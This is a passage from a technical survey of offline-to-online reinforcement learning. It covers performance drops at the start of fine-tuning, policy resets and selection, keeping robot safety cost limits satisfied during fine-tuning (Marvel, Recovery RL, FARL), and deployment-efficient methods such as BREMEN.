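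This fits the claim that weak policies need the old data to keep the critic stable. It doesn't establish the cause, because an agent can forget states it no longer visits without performing worse.

### Early losses and network resets

Li and colleagues judge a method mainly by its performance late in fine-tuning, but the method that does best by that measure can lose performance early on. The table shows averages for the 32 settings where the pretrained policy was stronger than the data. Drops and gains are relative to the pretrained policy, on a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance.

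| Method | Largest drop, 50,000 steps | Best gain, 50,000 steps | Largest drop, 500,000 steps | Best gain, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Warm-up | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Offline penalty | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Offline data | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Offline data and reset | 0.62 | −0.03 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Offline data and penalty | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

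The warm-up beat the offline penalty in 27 of these settings, but its performance drop was barely smaller than that of plain fine-tuning. Combining offline data with the penalty reduced the drop most but gave the smallest long-run gain. A method that "preserves the policy" in this framework can therefore still lose much of the policy's performance during fine-tuning.

The conflict is sharper in inferior settings, where the policy is weaker than the data. Random weights are often easier to train than weights adapted to a fixed dataset, but resetting the network discards everything the policy has learned. Offline replay with a reset still beat offline replay alone in 13 of the 23 inferior settings. After 500,000 steps, the best result with a reset averaged 0.10 above the dataset's return, compared with 0.02 without one. After 50,000 steps, both were about 0.4 below the dataset's return.

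Resetting a policy loses little if it almost never succeeds. But on the Adroit pen task, where every recorded episode succeeded, a Cal-QL policy that succeeded 66 percent of the time also counts as inferior to the dataset, and a reset would replace it with an untrained one. The recordings can't control the robot while the new policy learns, so to avoid failures the operator would need the human or controller that produced them to take over.

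Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, try to get the benefit of new weights without losing the learned behavior. They first trained IQL on a maze dataset for between 250,000 and 2 million updates. The policies performed about equally well offline, but those with more training improved less online. They also had fewer active units (internal units of the network that produce a nonzero output for a typical state). Longer training changes the critic as well, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the policy network caused the smaller improvement.

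The REFIT method creates a new policy network and trains it to copy the old policy's actions on the offline states. During copying, a random subset of the network's units stays frozen at their initial values. Online learning then updates all the units. The critic stays the same. Summed over 16 tasks, REFIT raised IQL's score from 826 to 1,119 and Cal-QL's from 831 to 1,000. Adding a second critic to IQL, as Shin and colleagues do, gave 1,004. REFIT's gains were uneven. One puzzle task accounted for a quarter of the improvement over IQL, and Cal-QL's score on one half-cheetah dataset fell from 65 to 51. An operator would also have to test the copy before deploying it, since small differences from the old policy's actions can add up over an episode.

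### When the budget is too short

Even a suitable method may not have enough time to improve performance. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL As Online RL Subroutines*, Su, Luo and Zhang (2025) gave their agents no initial dataset and limited them to 1.5 million steps. An SAC agent first learned from scratch. IQL then trained a policy offline, either on the agent's whole history or on 200,000 new steps from its best saved policy. IQL fine-tuned the resulting policy for the last 400,000 to 450,000 steps.

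Fine-tuning lowered the average score in five of six cases, which covered three simulated bodies with both kinds of dataset. Scores are scaled so that SAC with the full budget gets 100. One walker agent fell from 91 to 66, while one hopper agent lost less than a point. The other walker agent, the only one to improve, rose from 83 to 88. When Su and colleagues extended hopper fine-tuning to a million steps, performance fell sharply, then recovered and finished above its starting level. Researchers who stop during the dip can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from those who train for longer.

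Their datasets also show a weakness of using average returns. Two hopper datasets had nearly the same average, 50 and 51, but Cal-QL learned a policy scoring 54 from one and 103 from the other. In the less useful dataset, a few episodes had much higher returns than the rest, and Su and colleagues suggest that a pessimistic algorithm fails to exploit such episodes. An average also doesn't show which states and actions the data cover, and the theory behind Hybrid Q-learning depends on that coverage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out coverage, which they treat as a secondary factor.

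In their experiments, Su and colleagues used 50,000 of a million total steps to test IQL's policy at intervals during offline training, and kept the best version. This gave a higher average score in all 12 environments than using those steps for more SAC training.

### Classifying a case

The 600 episodes in the "partial" Kitchen dataset average 0.586 on a scale where 1 means completing all four subtasks. An engineer can compute this average without running the robot again. In Li and colleagues' runs, policies trained on these same episodes averaged 0.764 with Cal-QL, 0.222 with imitation and 0.133 with ReBRAC. Under the framework, the engineer should therefore preserve the policy after Cal-QL but the data after imitation or ReBRAC.

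The engineer still has to test the actual policy, because Cal-QL's scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 across runs. Assume that its true average is 0.764 and that scores vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.3. The policy's lead over the data is 0.178, which exceeds the 0.05 margin by 0.128. For an 80 percent chance of confirming this with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the engineer needs about

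$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.84)\times 0.3}{0.128}\right)^2 \approx 34 \text{ episodes}.$$

At 300 steps per episode and ten commands a second, this takes about 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes, plus the time to reset between episodes. WSRL's warm-up runs the frozen policy for 5,000 steps, so half of these steps can also serve as the warm-up.

The same test needs many more episodes when the policy and the data perform similarly. If each episode either succeeds or fails, and the success rates are 50 percent for the data and 60 percent for the policy, it needs about 600 episodes, or five hours of robot time. With such a small difference, it also matters less which source the engineer preserves.

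The choice of method depends on both the classification and how large a drop in performance the engineer can accept. For the Cal-QL policy, the classification points to the warm-up, but this method had an average drop of 0.33 within 50,000 steps across the superior settings. If the engineer can't accept such a drop, combining offline data with the penalty is the better choice, despite its smaller long-run gain.

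### Choosing among several pretrained policies

An engineer with several pretrained policies has to divide the online steps between testing them and improving them. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained 16 candidates per dataset, using four algorithms with four settings each. Their method repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

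1. Fine-tune the most promising candidate for 10,000 steps.
2. Test it for another 10,000 steps, which is at least ten episodes.
3. Forecast its future returns from its recent results, and take the 95th percentile of the forecast as its upper bound.
4. Continue with the candidate that has the highest upper bound.

The method uses offline estimates of the candidates' returns only to decide the order in which it first tries them. An uncertain forecast raises the upper bound, so the method can retry a candidate with erratic results. At the end, it outputs the version with the best test result.

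The table shows average scores on 16 locomotion datasets, with four seeds each. A score of 100 represents the best policy any candidate could have reached within the budget.

| Strategy | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Choose by offline estimate, no fine-tuning | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Choose by offline estimate, then fine-tune | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Test all 16 online, no fine-tuning | 78.5 | 75.1 |
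| Adaptive selection and fine-tuning | 85.0 | 82.6 |

Most of the advantage comes from testing the policies online. Testing all 16 without improving any of them scored far higher than fine-tuning the one that looked best offline. The adaptive method scored about seven points higher than testing alone. The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of testing every candidate briefly and using the remaining steps to fine-tune the best one.

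Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the share of testing to 1,000 of every 5,000 steps. Their version fits a straight line to each candidate's recent results and chooses the candidate with the smallest

$$\frac{\text{best result so far} - \text{forecast}}{\text{uncertainty of the forecast}}.$$

If the best result so far is 80, a candidate with a forecast of 75 and an uncertainty of 5 has a ratio of (80 − 75)/5 = 1. A candidate with a forecast of 50 and an uncertainty of 40 has a ratio of (80 − 50)/40 = 0.75. The program fine-tunes the second candidate next because its ratio is lower.

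With a million steps on 23 datasets, the method scored 82.3, compared with 64.3 for fine-tuning one randomly chosen candidate and 63.1 for dividing the steps equally among all 16. With 750,000 steps, the scores were 76.6, 63.2 and 60.8. The method worked less well on the simulated swimmer and the four-legged ant, where candidates could go a long time without improving, so it sometimes used up its steps before finding one that improved.

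Both papers score only the policy selected at the end, but on a real system every candidate, including those that perform badly, would have to run at least briefly to be tested. In the later paper's maze tasks, the pretrained candidates scored worse on average than random actions.

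## Keeping safety constraints satisfied through the transition

A policy can lose reward while staying within a safety limit, or gain reward by breaking it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, saw both when they directly fine-tuned policies from safe offline training, with a cost limit of 20 per episode. In a simulated task called BallCircle, the reward fell from 166 to 55 within 100 updates, and the cost fell from 11 to 0. On the half-cheetah, the reward rose from 113 to 1,696 within 800 updates, but the cost rose from 17 to 181. Judged by return alone, the half-cheetah result looks better, even though it broke the cost limit. The guarantees of conservative exploration wouldn't have ruled it out, because they concern return.

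### The constrained decision process and its multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $L$ to the ordinary one. For the peg task, the cost could be 1 whenever the arm presses too hard on the frame and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for

$$\max_\pi R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le L,$$

where $R(\pi)$ and $C(\pi)$ are the policy's expected discounted totals of reward and cost. The usual approach combines the two in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

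$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\pi\ \big[R(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - L)\big].$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price, in reward, of each unit of cost. The program improves the policy at the current price and then adjusts the price with a step called dual ascent,

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - L)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

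Suppose a safe policy is at the limit, and a risky one earns 5 more reward but exceeds the limit by 10. The risky policy's advantage is $5 - 10\lambda$, so training favors it until $\lambda$ passes 0.5. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.01, each update adds 0.1, and the two policies tie after five updates. Chen and colleagues ran three episodes per update, and at that rate the agent would run 15 episodes above the limit before the tie.

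Keeping the multiplier fixed avoids this delay but requires knowing the right value in advance. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested five fixed values on a simulated drone. Under the strictest of three cost limits, the smallest multiplier led to 18 times the permitted cost and the middle one to 2.5 times. The two largest brought the cost to zero, but large multipliers also reduced reward.

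### Limits on average cost and limits in every state

The constraint above limits only expected cost, so a policy with zero cost in nine of every ten episodes and a cost of 200 in the tenth satisfies a limit of 20. This may be acceptable when the cost measures fuel use or wear, but not when it measures collisions.

A stricter constraint applies at every step. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, express it with a function $h(s)$ that is positive when a state violates the constraint. The value

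$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_t h(s_t)$$

is the worst violation on the path from $s$ under the policy that best avoids violations. A state is feasible if this value is zero or less, which means that some policy can still avoid every future violation.

A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from a wall and can't steer around it, its state is already infeasible, meaning that it can't avoid a collision. A cost that registers only collisions is still zero at this point, so a program that responds only to a nonzero cost reacts too late.

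### Low estimates for reward, high estimates for cost

Cautious critics should underestimate reward but overestimate cost. If two cost critics estimate 3 and 8 for an untried movement, taking the lower value, as many ensemble methods do for reward, would make the movement look safer. Keswani and colleagues therefore take the higher of two cost estimates and the lower of two reward estimates.

CQL's penalty must also be reversed for costs, so that a conservative safety critic raises cost estimates on actions the data don't support. CPQ, the offline method Chen and colleagues used for most of their pretraining, does this with actions from a generative model. It also ignores the reward of any action whose estimated cost exceeds a threshold.

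### What goes wrong at the switch

When fine-tuning begins, the cost critic has to estimate costs for states that were not in its offline data. Costs are usually rare in that data, so the critic learns to assign almost no cost to nearly all familiar actions, while CPQ trains it to assign high costs to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the inertia they saw in BallCircle to this combination. The agent stayed near its old behavior and left most of its cost allowance unused.

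Underestimating a cost is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the critic estimates a cost of 2 for an unfamiliar state that really costs 30, the agent may go there for the reward and discover the mistake only by incurring the cost. The agent also corrects overestimated rewards through trial, but it loses only reward in doing so. Overestimated costs tend to persist, as underestimated rewards do.

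The multiplier can also start at the wrong value, which Chen and colleagues call Lagrange multiplier mismatch. In BallCircle, the offline algorithm BEAR-lag ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, while SAC-lag, a version of SAC with a multiplier, needed about 0.65 online. With the step size from the earlier example, a policy with zero cost would lower the multiplier by 0.2 per update. At that rate, going from 1,500 to 0.65 would take about 7,500 updates, but the fine-tuning run had 500.

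Starting the multiplier at zero instead causes the delay in the earlier example. Using ordinary dual ascent after correcting the critics, Chen and colleagues found that starting the multiplier at 0.65 kept the cost under control, while starting it at 0 led to significant violations and slower learning. This is good evidence that the starting value matters by itself, but they found 0.65 by experiment, which an operator with one real system could not safely do.

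### Marvel: realigned critics and a faster multiplier

Marvel, Chen and colleagues' method, corrects both problems in three steps:

1. Train a policy, a reward critic and a cost critic offline.
2. Freeze the policy and retrain both critics on the same data, without the offline penalties. This is value pre-alignment.
3. Fine-tune the policy and critics online with SAC-lag, while a controller sets the multiplier from recent costs.

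In the second step, the target for the cost critic is

$$c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_0}\big[\bar{Q}_c(s',a') - \alpha_c\log\pi_0(a'|s')\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the frozen policy and $\alpha_c$ a small weight. The reward critic's target has the same form. The logarithmic term generally raises the estimates where the policy is uncertain, which makes uncertain actions look both more rewarding and more costly.

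Chen and colleagues checked whether the critics ranked state-action pairs in the same order as the totals that followed in simulation. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. The results for the cost critic were:

| Task | Where the test started | Before realignment | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | Pairs from the dataset | 0.17 | 0.83 |
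| BallCircle | Random pairs | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| CarRun | Pairs from the dataset | −0.43 | 0.49 |
| CarRun | Random pairs | −0.24 | 0.13 |

Before realignment, three of the four rankings were partly reversed. Afterwards, the rankings were much better on familiar pairs. In CarRun, however, the cost critic was still nearly uninformative on random pairs, where a safety critic matters most.

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on each critic's error after $K$ rounds of realignment:

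$$\|Q_K - \hat{Q}^{\pi_0}\| \ \le\ \frac{\sqrt{C_0\,\epsilon}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^K\,\|Q_0 - \hat{Q}^{\pi_0}\|.$$

Here $\hat{Q}^{\pi_0}$ is the target critic for realignment, $\epsilon$ is the approximation error, and $C_0$ bounds how much more often the policy may visit any state-action pair than that pair appears in the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 500 rounds shrink the initial error to less than 1 percent of its original size, but the first term multiplies $\sqrt{C_0\epsilon}$ by 100. The norm is the root-mean-square error over the pairs that the frozen policy visits, so the theorem describes the critics before fine-tuning and does not bound violations once the policy starts to change.

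### How the controller sets the price

Marvel's controller is a variant of the PID controllers common in engineering. With $e$ for the latest cost minus the limit, it computes

$$\lambda = \max(0,\ K_p\,\tilde{e} + I + K_d\,D), \qquad I \leftarrow \max(0,\ I + K_i\,e).$$

The first term reacts to the current violation, using a smoothed value $\tilde{e}$. The second accumulates past violations, as dual ascent does. The third reacts to any recent rise $D$ in the smoothed cost.

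In the earlier example, suppose $K_i$ is 0.01 and $K_p$ is 0.05, and ignore the smoothing and the third term. After one violation of 10, the multiplier is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the agent switches to the safe policy immediately. The safe policy is exactly at the limit, so the $K_p$ term vanishes, the multiplier drops to 0.1, and the risky policy looks better again. The agent alternates between the two until the accumulated term reaches 0.5. This still takes five risky rounds, but they are spread over nine rounds instead of being consecutive.

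Real policies change gradually instead of jumping between two options, but Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern. With a standard PID controller, the average cost was close to the limit, and the actual cost often exceeded it substantially. Marvel therefore also adapts the strength of the controller. After each update, it multiplies $K_p$ by

$$1 + \alpha\,\frac{\bar{c} - L}{\bar{c}},$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average recent cost, and it adjusts $K_i$ in a similar way. Both can range from a tenth of their initial value to ten times that value.

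This rule weakens the controller faster than it strengthens it. With a limit of 20 and $\alpha = 0.1$, an average cost of 5 multiplies $K_p$ by 0.7, while an average cost of 30 multiplies it by only 1.033. Seven updates at the low cost reduce $K_p$ to its minimum, and restoring it takes about 70 updates at the high cost. A long cautious start could therefore leave the controller weak when the agent begins to explore. Chen and colleagues found that different adaptation rates gave similar rewards and costs by the end of training, but early violations could still have differed.

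### Marvel's costs during and after learning

The table shows reward and cost in six simulated tasks, averaged over five runs. "Early" means after a fifth of the updates, and the cost limit is 20.

| Task | Offline policy | Direct fine-tuning, early | Direct fine-tuning, end | Marvel, early | Marvel, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166, 11 | 55, 0 | 177, 18.5 | 580, 19.2 | 604, 19.8 |
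| BallRun | 262, 3 | 346, 22.1 | 132, 23.0 | 276, 5.8 | 307, 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 265, 14 | 73, 71.1 | 142, 24.1 | 331, 18.8 | 341, 19.5 |
| CarRun | 544, 72 | 384, 64.4 | 391, 16.9 | 538, 17.0 | 548, 18.2 |
| AntCircle | 4, 39 | 1.1, 0 | 1.3, 0 | 4.0, 0 | 5.6, 0.9 |
| Half-cheetah | 113, 17 | 1,696, 180.5 | 974, 15.4 | 1,344, 19.2 | 1,545, 20.0 |

Two of the offline policies were already above the limit, so safe offline training does not guarantee a safe start. Direct fine-tuning exceeded the limit in four tasks at the early checkpoint and in two at the end. Marvel was within the limit at both checkpoints in every task.

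Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Marvel's cost can still spike when fine-tuning begins, before the controller brings it down. In CarRun, when they pretrained with BEAR-lag instead of CPQ, the cost rose from 17 offline to 60 at the early checkpoint and ended at 19.2. On the half-cheetah, the average cost was 20.0, so some runs were probably above the limit. All these figures are averages in simulation, and Chen and colleagues don't prove a bound on the cost during learning.

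Chen and colleagues also plotted the highest reward against the total cost during training. Marvel reached a higher reward than the other methods at the same total cost. Total cost measures violations during learning better than the final cost does, but it can't distinguish many small violations from a few severe ones.

Marvel needed both its realigned critics and its controller. When ordinary dual ascent replaced the controller, the cost took much longer to fall. Even with the controller, the agent barely improved if it kept the original critics, much as in direct fine-tuning. The comparison with direct fine-tuning is less clear, because according to the paper's main text every competing method used Marvel's controller, while the appendix describes direct fine-tuning as running without it.

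Using the pretrained policy as a guide did not keep the agents safe in these tests. In BallCircle, the pretrained policy had a cost of 11, but JSRL ended with a cost of 165 and PEX with 40. Both methods used Marvel's controller, but neither had realigned critics.

### Guided Online Distillation

Guided Online Distillation, or GOLD, also uses a pretrained policy as a guide. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Online Distillation*, proposed it as a way to improve safe reinforcement learning with offline demonstrations. It has two stages:

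1. Train a decision transformer offline. This is a large sequence model that predicts actions from earlier states and a target return.
2. Use it to guide a much smaller policy network through online safe reinforcement learning, and deploy the small network.

The second stage is needed because the large transformer is too slow for tasks such as driving. Li (2024) reports that the small policy outperformed both the transformer and online safe reinforcement learning, on benchmark tasks and on driving scenarios built from recordings by the self-driving company Waymo. These results cover only the final policy GOLD produces, which may still have caused many violations while it was learning.

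Chen and colleagues used JSRL in place of GOLD because the two guide the learner in much the same way and they considered GOLD's large model an unfair advantage. JSRL's high costs are therefore a reason for concern about GOLD, but they did not test GOLD itself. They also fine-tuned a smaller decision transformer that takes a cost target as input. It finished above the cost limit in four of the six tasks, but its fine-tuning was not designed for safety.

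### Recovery policies and safety critics

A multiplier changes the policy only after costs have occurred. *Recovery RL* (2020) describes a method that intervenes before a predicted violation. It has three steps:

1. Use offline data to learn which regions tend to lead to violations.
2. Online, let a task policy that pursues only reward propose each action.
3. If a violation is likely, let a separate recovery policy guide the agent to safety.

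The prediction comes from a safety critic, which estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big],$$

where $c$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If a violation is certain in $k$ steps, the value is $\gamma_{\text{safe}}^k$. With $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.9$ and a threshold of 0.4, the recovery policy takes over eight steps before the violation. If the robot needs ten steps to stop, that is too late even with a perfect critic.

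*Recovery RL* compared its method with five earlier ones in six simulated domains and on a physical robot that avoided obstacles using camera images. The method traded off violations against task successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently in simulation and 3 times more efficiently on the robot. These figures are relative, so a method can do this well and still cause more violations than an operator can accept.

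### Predicting failures a few steps ahead

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, adapted this idea to offline-to-online learning. Their method, FARL, replaces the safety critic with a world model, a network that predicts the next state and whether it involves a failure. It works as follows:

1. Train a task policy, a recovery policy and the world model offline, using separate demonstrations of the task, of recoveries and of failures.
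2. Online, before each action, let the world model simulate the next few steps and add up the predicted failures, with later ones discounted.
3. If the total exceeds a threshold, carry out the recovery policy's action instead.
4. Train the task policy on the resulting data, and keep the recovery policy and world model fixed.

The simulated tests involved pushing a puck or hitting a ball without sending it out of bounds, and pushing objects without hitting a wall or a vase. Every failure would have required a person to step in. Over a million online steps, FARL had on average 44 percent fewer failed episodes than Uni-O4, the same fine-tuning method without protection. The table shows the results when Li and colleagues replaced FARL's world model with the critic from *Recovery RL*, or its recovery policy with a planner that used the world model.

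| Task | FARL | Recovery RL's critic | Planner instead of recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Soccer within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Pushing a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Pushing past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The difference is clearest in soccer, where the ball keeps rolling after the robot touches it. In the last task, results varied so much between runs that the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Even FARL had hundreds or thousands of failures per task, so on real equipment it would reduce damage but fall far short of guaranteeing safety.

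On a real Franka arm, FARL reduced failures by an average of 73 percent across three tasks, with 50 training episodes per task. This figure counts failed steps, so one long failure can count many times. It also excludes the failures that operators staged, by steering the robot, to train the world model. Staging failures under supervision may be acceptable when only a cheap object is at risk, but not when a person is nearby.

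FARL's average return on the real robot rose by 11 percent during fine-tuning, while Uni-O4's rose by about 15 percent from a lower starting point. FARL's final return was well above Uni-O4's in one task and close to it in the other two. Preventing failures therefore didn't noticeably reduce final performance.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same simulated policies with three standard safe online algorithms, including a version of PPO with a multiplier. FARL achieved much higher returns, but the comparison includes only returns for the other three. They may have caused few failures despite their low returns, as direct fine-tuning did in BallCircle.

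The theorem in *Failure-Aware RL* is about return. It states that replacing risky actions improves learning if two main conditions hold:

- The recovery policy chooses a safe action with high probability.
- Safe actions have a higher average advantage than risky ones in the same state.

Failures can still add up under the first condition. If each intervention works 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 100 interventions is 63 percent. The second condition excludes the hardest case, in which the risky action earns more reward.

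A threshold can also disturb learning. With a threshold of 0.4, predicted risks of 0.39 and 0.41 can lead to completely different actions in almost identical states. Cao, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, avoid this abrupt change by building the safety response into the policy, which becomes gradually more protective as risk rises. They report strong safety in simulated control tasks and tested the method on a physical cart-pole, a cart that balances an upright pole. Their experiments concern safe online learning in general, so they don't show how well the method handles a critic pretrained on fixed data.

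### What safe offline training can supply

Other recent safe offline methods don't address fine-tuning, but they could provide different starting points for it. Keswani and colleagues' method uses a hazard critic to separate feasible from infeasible states, and a policy that samples actions more narrowly near a predicted violation. It met the cost limits on all the offline benchmark tasks they tested.

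Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy only to keep safety costs low and another to seek reward within the range of actions the first treats as safe. The first policy could serve as a guide or recovery policy during online fine-tuning, though it would need testing in the states the learner reaches there.

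Koirala and colleagues describe their cost critic's loss as discouraging underestimated costs, but the formula penalizes a state's cost estimate more for being too high than for being too low. If half the recorded actions in a state cost 0 and half cost 10, an asymmetry setting of 0.9 gives an estimate of 1. That estimate is reasonable for an agent that keeps choosing the safest recorded actions. During fine-tuning, the agent also pursues reward, so its actual cost could be much higher.

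In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a single transformer policy that accepts different cost limits without retraining. An operator could start with a stricter limit than necessary and relax it later. The paper also gives a bound on the gap between the requested and actual results for this kind of policy. The bound contains the factor $1/p + 2$, where $p$ is a lower bound on the probability that recorded behavior achieves the requested return and cost together. The factor is 12 if $p$ is 10 percent and 102 if $p$ is 1 percent. Asking for high reward and low cost therefore doesn't reliably produce both when few recorded episodes achieved that combination.

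### What a guarantee would require

Methods from control theory, such as control barrier functions, can show that a limit holds in every state, which an average over training runs cannot. They define a set of safe states and allow only actions that keep the system inside it. For the car, a state is safe if the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance, $v^2/(2b)$, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ the braking rate. The learning policy can take any action that keeps this condition true, so the limit holds even when its critics are wrong.

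The guarantee depends on the model of the system. At 10 m/s, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, but 20 metres if a wet road halves the braking rate. A filter designed for the dry road would let the car get too close to stop in time. The filter also needs accurate measurements of speed and distance. For a robot hand that manipulates objects by camera, there may be no reliable formula for the safe set. Learning the set from data lets the method apply to more systems, but the learned set can be wrong in the same unfamiliar states as any other critic.

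Without a reliable model, an operator can only estimate the risk from trials. If a fixed policy completes 50 independent episodes without a failure, its failure rate could still be almost 6 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 failure-free episodes. The policy must also stay the same throughout the test, but ordinary fine-tuning changes it every few steps.

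## Updating the deployed policy only a few times

An operator can keep a policy fixed long enough to test it by letting it collect a large batch of data, retraining offline, and releasing the new policy only after a review. In *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) introduced a measure called deployment efficiency, which counts how many different policies collect data during learning. Fewer is better. Sample efficiency instead counts transitions, whichever policy collected them.

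If $I$ policies each collect $B$ transitions, the total is $I \times B$. A million transitions can come from five fixed policies that collect 200,000 each, or from an agent like SAC that changes its policy after every step. In the peg-insertion trial, the policy changed about 3,000 times in seven minutes. If every new policy needed two weeks of review, five policies would take ten weeks and 500 would take about 19 years.

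Matsushima and colleagues argue that someone has to validate each policy because safety methods that involve neural networks often give no guarantee in practice. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) add in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that a new medical treatment or teaching strategy has to pass time-consuming internal tests, while a system with many users can gather a lot of data quickly. Installing a new policy on a robot can involve physical work. Alternating between offline and online training doesn't necessarily reduce the number of policies. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* notes that its online phases are full online learning, with no limit on policy changes.

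### BREMEN: large changes between few deployments

With few deployments, each round of offline training has to improve the policy a lot without trusting predictions that the data don't support. Matsushima and colleagues' method, BREMEN, uses dynamics models, networks that predict the next state from the present state and action. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the current policy unchanged and collect 100,000 or 200,000 transitions.
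2. Train five dynamics models on all the data so far.
3. Train a new policy to imitate the one just deployed, using only the latest batch.
4. Improve the new policy on imagined episodes, in which a randomly chosen model predicts each step.
5. Deploy the result.

Switching between models makes it harder for the policy to exploit an error in one of them. If one model wrongly predicts a reward of 1 for some movement and the other four correctly predict 0, the movement earns only 0.2 on average.

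The fourth step also limits how far the policy can move in each update. The average KL divergence between the old and new policies must stay below $\delta$, which is 0.05 on most tasks. But BREMEN makes 2,000 updates per round, or 6,000 on the hopper, so the total change can still be large. Matsushima and colleagues prove a bound on the distance from the data-collecting policy that includes the term $T\sqrt{\delta/2}$, where $T$ is the number of updates. The distance can never exceed 1, and with $\delta = 0.05$ this term passes 1 after seven updates, so the bound doesn't restrict the distance at the settings they used. Their measurements are better evidence, because policies that started from imitation stayed closer to the last deployed policy than policies with an explicit penalty but no imitation start.

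The main experiments began with a random policy on four simulated bodies. BREMEN used five deployments for the ant and half-cheetah and ten for the hopper and walker.

| Method | Policies that collected data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BREMEN | 5 or 10 | Learned successful policies |
| SAC and three other methods under the same limit | 5 or 10 | Often made little or no progress |
| ME-TRPO, an earlier model-based method, without the limit | 500 | Worse than BREMEN |
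| SAC without the limit | 100,000 to 500,000 | Needed far fewer transitions and sometimes finished higher |

BREMEN therefore needs fewer deployments but uses somewhat more data and sometimes reaches lower final performance. The number of updates between deployments also mattered, and Matsushima and colleagues chose it by trying three values in simulation. On a real system, each trial would take another five or ten deployments.

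A separate offline test more closely resembles updating a working policy. Matsushima and colleagues used 100,000 transitions from a half-trained SAC agent to train and compare BREMEN, plain imitation, and BRAC, which penalizes departures from the behavior policy.

| Body | Average return in the data | Imitation | BRAC | BREMEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,191 | 1,330 | −157 | 1,633 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,066 | 4,266 | 2,505 | 6,095 |
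| Hopper | 1,128 | 1,322 | 1,310 | 2,191 |
| Walker | 1,376 | 1,426 | 2,162 | 2,132 |

BREMEN improved on the data in all four cases. BRAC's policies for the ant and half-cheetah were much worse than the working policies they would have replaced, so operators need to review a policy before releasing it, even after cautious offline training.

### Why each deployment needs varied data

To study how few deployments are enough, Huang and colleagues define an algorithm's deployment complexity as the number of deployments, $K$, after which it outputs a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Each deployment may collect at most $N$ episodes. The algorithm must fix $N$ in advance, and $N$ may grow only polynomially with the size of the task and the required accuracy. Without this polynomial limit, one deployment could try an exponentially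 large number of policies.

The analysis covers linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. For episodes of $H$ steps, the worst case requires at least on the order of

$$dH \ \text{ deployments with deterministic policies}, \qquad \frac{H}{\lceil\log_d(NH)\rceil} \ \text{ with arbitrary policies.}$$

A simple example shows where the two bounds come from. Suppose an assembly task has 20 stages with five options each, and only one option per stage lets the robot continue. A deterministic policy always tries the same option, so a thousand episodes reveal no more than a single episode. In the worst case, the robot fails with four options at every stage, which takes 80 deployments.

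A mixture of policies can try different options in different episodes. Four stages have $5^4 = 625$ possible sequences, so a deployment of 1,000 episodes can test them all and find the correct one. Five stages have 3,125, which is too many. The robot therefore advances four stages per deployment and needs five deployments for the whole task. Collecting more data in each deployment helps little, because each extra stage requires five times as many episodes.

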